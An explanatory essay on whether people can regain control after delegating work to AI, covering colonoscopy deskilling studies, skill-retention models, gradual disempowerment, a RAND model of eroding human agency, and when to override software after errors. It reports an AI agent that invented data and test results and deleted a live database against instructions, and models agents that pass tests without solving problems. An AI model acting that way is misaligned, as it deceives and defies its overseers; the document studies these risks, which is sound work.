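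### Do people lose the skill?

A bonus could restore the manager's attention within a week, but it wouldn't help if he could no longer recognize a good order. The best-known evidence of experts losing skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

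*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years' experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when the tool was off. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

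Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustment missed.

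Some of the results fit poorly with a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

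If the fall was real, it may have been a loss of attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether doctors perform worse after AI is taken away. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

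| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was gone than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be a temporary effect of moving between days with and without AI, which fades after people stop using it. That would make it easier to take a decision back.

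The trial is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues mention another study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

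Experiments with people who are still learning more often find harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, high school students with unrestricted AI did better than other students in maths practice but worse once they had to work alone. A tutor program that guided students step by step largely avoided this. In another, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Not every experiment found such a loss.

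Lowering the cost of AI help may make it harder for people to manage without it later. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people asked the AI for help more often when each request cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about when to rely on the AI. People who got this feedback relied on the AI less, and later did about as well alone as people who had never had it.

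These experiments last hours or weeks, so they can't show how much practice an expert needs over a career. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this. People learn when they work through a case in which the AI fails, and forget a little whenever they leave a case to the AI. To keep their skill, the share of cases they must work through is at least

rate of forgetting ÷ (rate of learning × AI's failure rate + rate of forgetting).

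The middle column gives the share people need if they learn ten times as fast from a failure as they forget when they aren't engaged. The last column gives the share they need if they also learn from checking a correct answer, a fifth as much as from a failure.

| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach | Correct answers also teach a little |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 5% | 67% | 29% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |

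People need more practice when the AI is better, because they see fewer failures to learn from. According to the paper's calculations for radiology, doctors would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat much of the purpose of having it. If doctors also learn a little from the AI's correct answers, the figure falls to about a third and depends much less on how good the AI is. An organisation therefore needs to know how much its staff learn from routine checking before it decides how much practice to give them.

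### When everyone delegates

Even if today's managers keep their skills, they will retire, and someone has to train their replacements. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and workers will invest less in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over the work. Fewer people can then do the job, which gives companies another reason to automate it.

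This is one step in a larger argument that humanity could lose control over its economy, governments and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without people. A supermarket needs cashiers, so cashiers can put pressure on it by striking. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, strikes lose their force, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens less.

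A company that keeps strict human oversight may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so competition pushes it to delegate more. People could use the state to resist this pressure, but companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become irreversible and say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to prevent it.

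The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in almost everything. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If people remain necessary for much important work, they keep some of their bargaining power. The argument also depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed, and how much comes from laws and elections that could survive even if people were no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the whole chain of events but don't estimate its probability.

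People can lose the ability to take back decisions even if AI replaces only some workers. Suppose ten supermarket chains use software to order stock, and each employs planners who could do it by hand. Each chain could save $1 million a year by dismissing its planners, and expects to hire some from another chain if its software fails. This works as long as the other chains keep their planners, but if all ten make the same reasonable decision, there will be nobody left to hire.

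Shared knowledge can decline in a similar way. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which good AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves, so they add less to what everyone knows. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off because society's general knowledge declines.

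Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose ways to measure such changes in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A group is decisive if it can settle the outcome when its members agree. A decisive group is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member. They track how decisive groups are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

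Take a pension fund whose board of five trustees decides by majority vote.

| Who decides | Minimal decisive groups | Groups with only people |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 groups of three | 10 |
| Three people | 3 groups of two | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 groups of three | 1 |
| One AI system, which informs the board | 1 group of one | 0 |

The second and third rows show two of the ways Moon and Boudreaux think people lose control: fewer people take part, or AI systems join the group that decides. In the third row, people still hold most of the seats, but nine of the ten groups include an AI. The last row is an example of what they call the terminal state, in which one minimal group decides everything.

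Park points out that AI can also reduce people's control by choosing the options they see. The table wouldn't show this. If software narrowed 40 investments to three before the five trustees voted, the figures in the first row would stay the same. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want evaluations to record when AI shapes the options. Vote counts also don't reveal inattention, since a trustee's vote still counts as human if the trustee approves every AI suggestion without reading it.

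In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that each decision to delegate can make sense while thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything. Control might then be hard to recover because the AI systems would have to agree to give it up, because people would lack the skills to take over, or because removing AI from so many connected processes would cost too much. The second and third reasons apply even to software that would never resist, and the supermarket chains face both. The model defines an end point but doesn't show how close any real institution is to it.

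### Can competition restore control?

People who worry less about this expect competition to correct bad delegation. A saver can leave a robo-adviser that serves her badly, and a chain whose software orders too much yoghurt will lose money until it changes software supplier. New tools can also give people abilities they didn't have before. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations that he couldn't before.

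In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) tests part of this argument with a model from the Bank for International Settlements. Firms in the model use AI agents that pursue both profit and a score that is worth nothing to the owner. For example, an agent might use computing power to pass a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The owner knows this but can't reverse the choice once the agent has used the computing power.

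Market prices limit how much computing power the agents divert, but they don't give owners any more control over the agents. When agents divert a lot, less useful AI work gets done, and firms want fewer workers to go with it. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents more reason to do it. The restraint therefore comes partly from lower wages.

The restraint can also fail. In the model, diversion makes a general crisis more likely, and a crisis destroys profits but not the agents' scores. Suppose another unit of useful work adds 10 to profit, while another unit of diversion adds 60 ÷ (1 + units already diverted) to the score. The agent diverts 5 units. If there is a 25% chance of a crisis that would destroy 80% of profits, another unit of useful work is worth only 8 to the agent, so it diverts 6.5 units. The extra diversion makes a crisis even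 more likely. An economy with the same technology can therefore settle at a low or a high level of diversion.

Each investor in AI ignores its own small effect on the risk of a crisis, so firms may buy too much AI capacity. But in one example with two industries, they buy too little, because more AI in one industry raises prices in the other and gives the agents there more reason to do useful work.

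Pinter finds that people aren't always better off when owners spend more on checking their agents. When every firm checks more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of the checks. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still help, because it reduces diversion and the risk of a crisis without reducing useful work.

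To gauge the scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Under their central answers, the economy had fairly little diversion and only one possible outcome, but under their pessimistic answers, losses could be much larger. Guesses by AI models are weak evidence about how AI will behave. The theory is more useful because it separates losses that fall on the owner, which give the owner a reason to act, from losses that everyone shares. A saver can leave a bad adviser but would still be exposed to a financial crisis that other people's advisers helped cause.

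### When to take over after an error

Even when people can take back control, they have to decide when it is worth the trouble. Errors by AI agents can come in clusters, so one mistake may mean that more will follow. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit invented data and test results, then deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes.

Suppose software makes an error on 5% of days, and each error costs $1,000. After an error, the risk of another rises by 30 percentage points, and this extra risk halves each day. A person who takes over makes no errors but costs $100 a day more than the software.

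| Day after the error | Risk with the software | Expected loss avoided | Gain from human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $350 | $250 |
| 2 | 20% | $200 | $100 |
| 3 | 12.5% | $125 | $25 |
| 4 | 8.75% | $87.50 | −$12.50 |

If switching is free, the person should take over for three days, for a total gain of $375. If each switch costs $100, taking over and handing back costs $200, and the gain falls to $175. If each switch costs $200, the person should leave the software in charge. The case for taking over is stronger than these figures indicate, because a further error under the software would raise the risk again.

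A high switching cost can also keep a person in control for too long. Once the risk is back to 5%, using the software saves $50 a day. If handing control back to the software costs $200, the switch is worthwhile only when more than four days of work remain.

Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a more detailed model that also lets a person choose how carefully to check. Higher switching fees made whoever started in control more likely to keep it. When the software started in control and errors hardly clustered, the best policy they found gave people control for 0.9% of the time. That share rose to 46.4% with moderate clustering and 73.6% with strong clustering. People's share fell sharply when human control became more expensive.

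The simulations assume that people notice errors at once and that their checks stop errors from spreading. If people notice errors late, waiting for a warning works less well, and Yan and colleagues say that steady supervision may be worth more. Their method does not provide an emergency stop, so a dangerous system would need a separate one.

Lost attention and skill matter most because they raise the cost of switching. A manager who did the ordering last month can take over in an hour, while one who hasn't done it for five years might need several days. If being out of practice raises the cost of each switch from $100 to $200, he should ignore a warning he would once have acted on.

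### Tests of whether control can return

Three measurements would show whether overriding the software gets harder with use. The first is how well people do without it over time. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes giving clinicians occasional cases with the AI off and comparing the results with their own earlier performance on similar cases. The comparison has to account for difficulty because people seek more help with hard cases. A study would need about 800 colonoscopies in each group, or more if doctors differ a lot, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one.

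The second is how long people take to resume a task. A supermarket chain could switch off the ordering software in a few shops for a day and time how long staff take to get orders as good as usual. The third is how many planted errors people catch. The chain needs all three because a poor result on each would need a different remedy.

| What the tests show | Likely problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
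| Managers order well alone but miss planted errors | Attention | A bonus for catching planted errors |
| They order badly alone and miss planted errors | Skill | Regular practice without the software |
| They do well on both but take days to resume | Missing staff, records or supplier contacts | Drills and written procedures |

To find out whether the software caused a decline, the chain could introduce it in randomly chosen shops first and give managers in all shops the same tests. It could also have some shops work without the software one day a month, to see whether that is enough practice. It should test managers both while they are using the software and some weeks after they stop, since the timing of the tests may partly explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

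Tests in one company can't show whether every company in an industry could take back control at the same time. To check this, a regulator could, for example, ask ten supermarket chains to name the people who would run their ordering by hand, then compare the lists. If all ten name the same agency, and it has 30 planners, the chains would have to share those 30, even if each chain looks prepared on its own.
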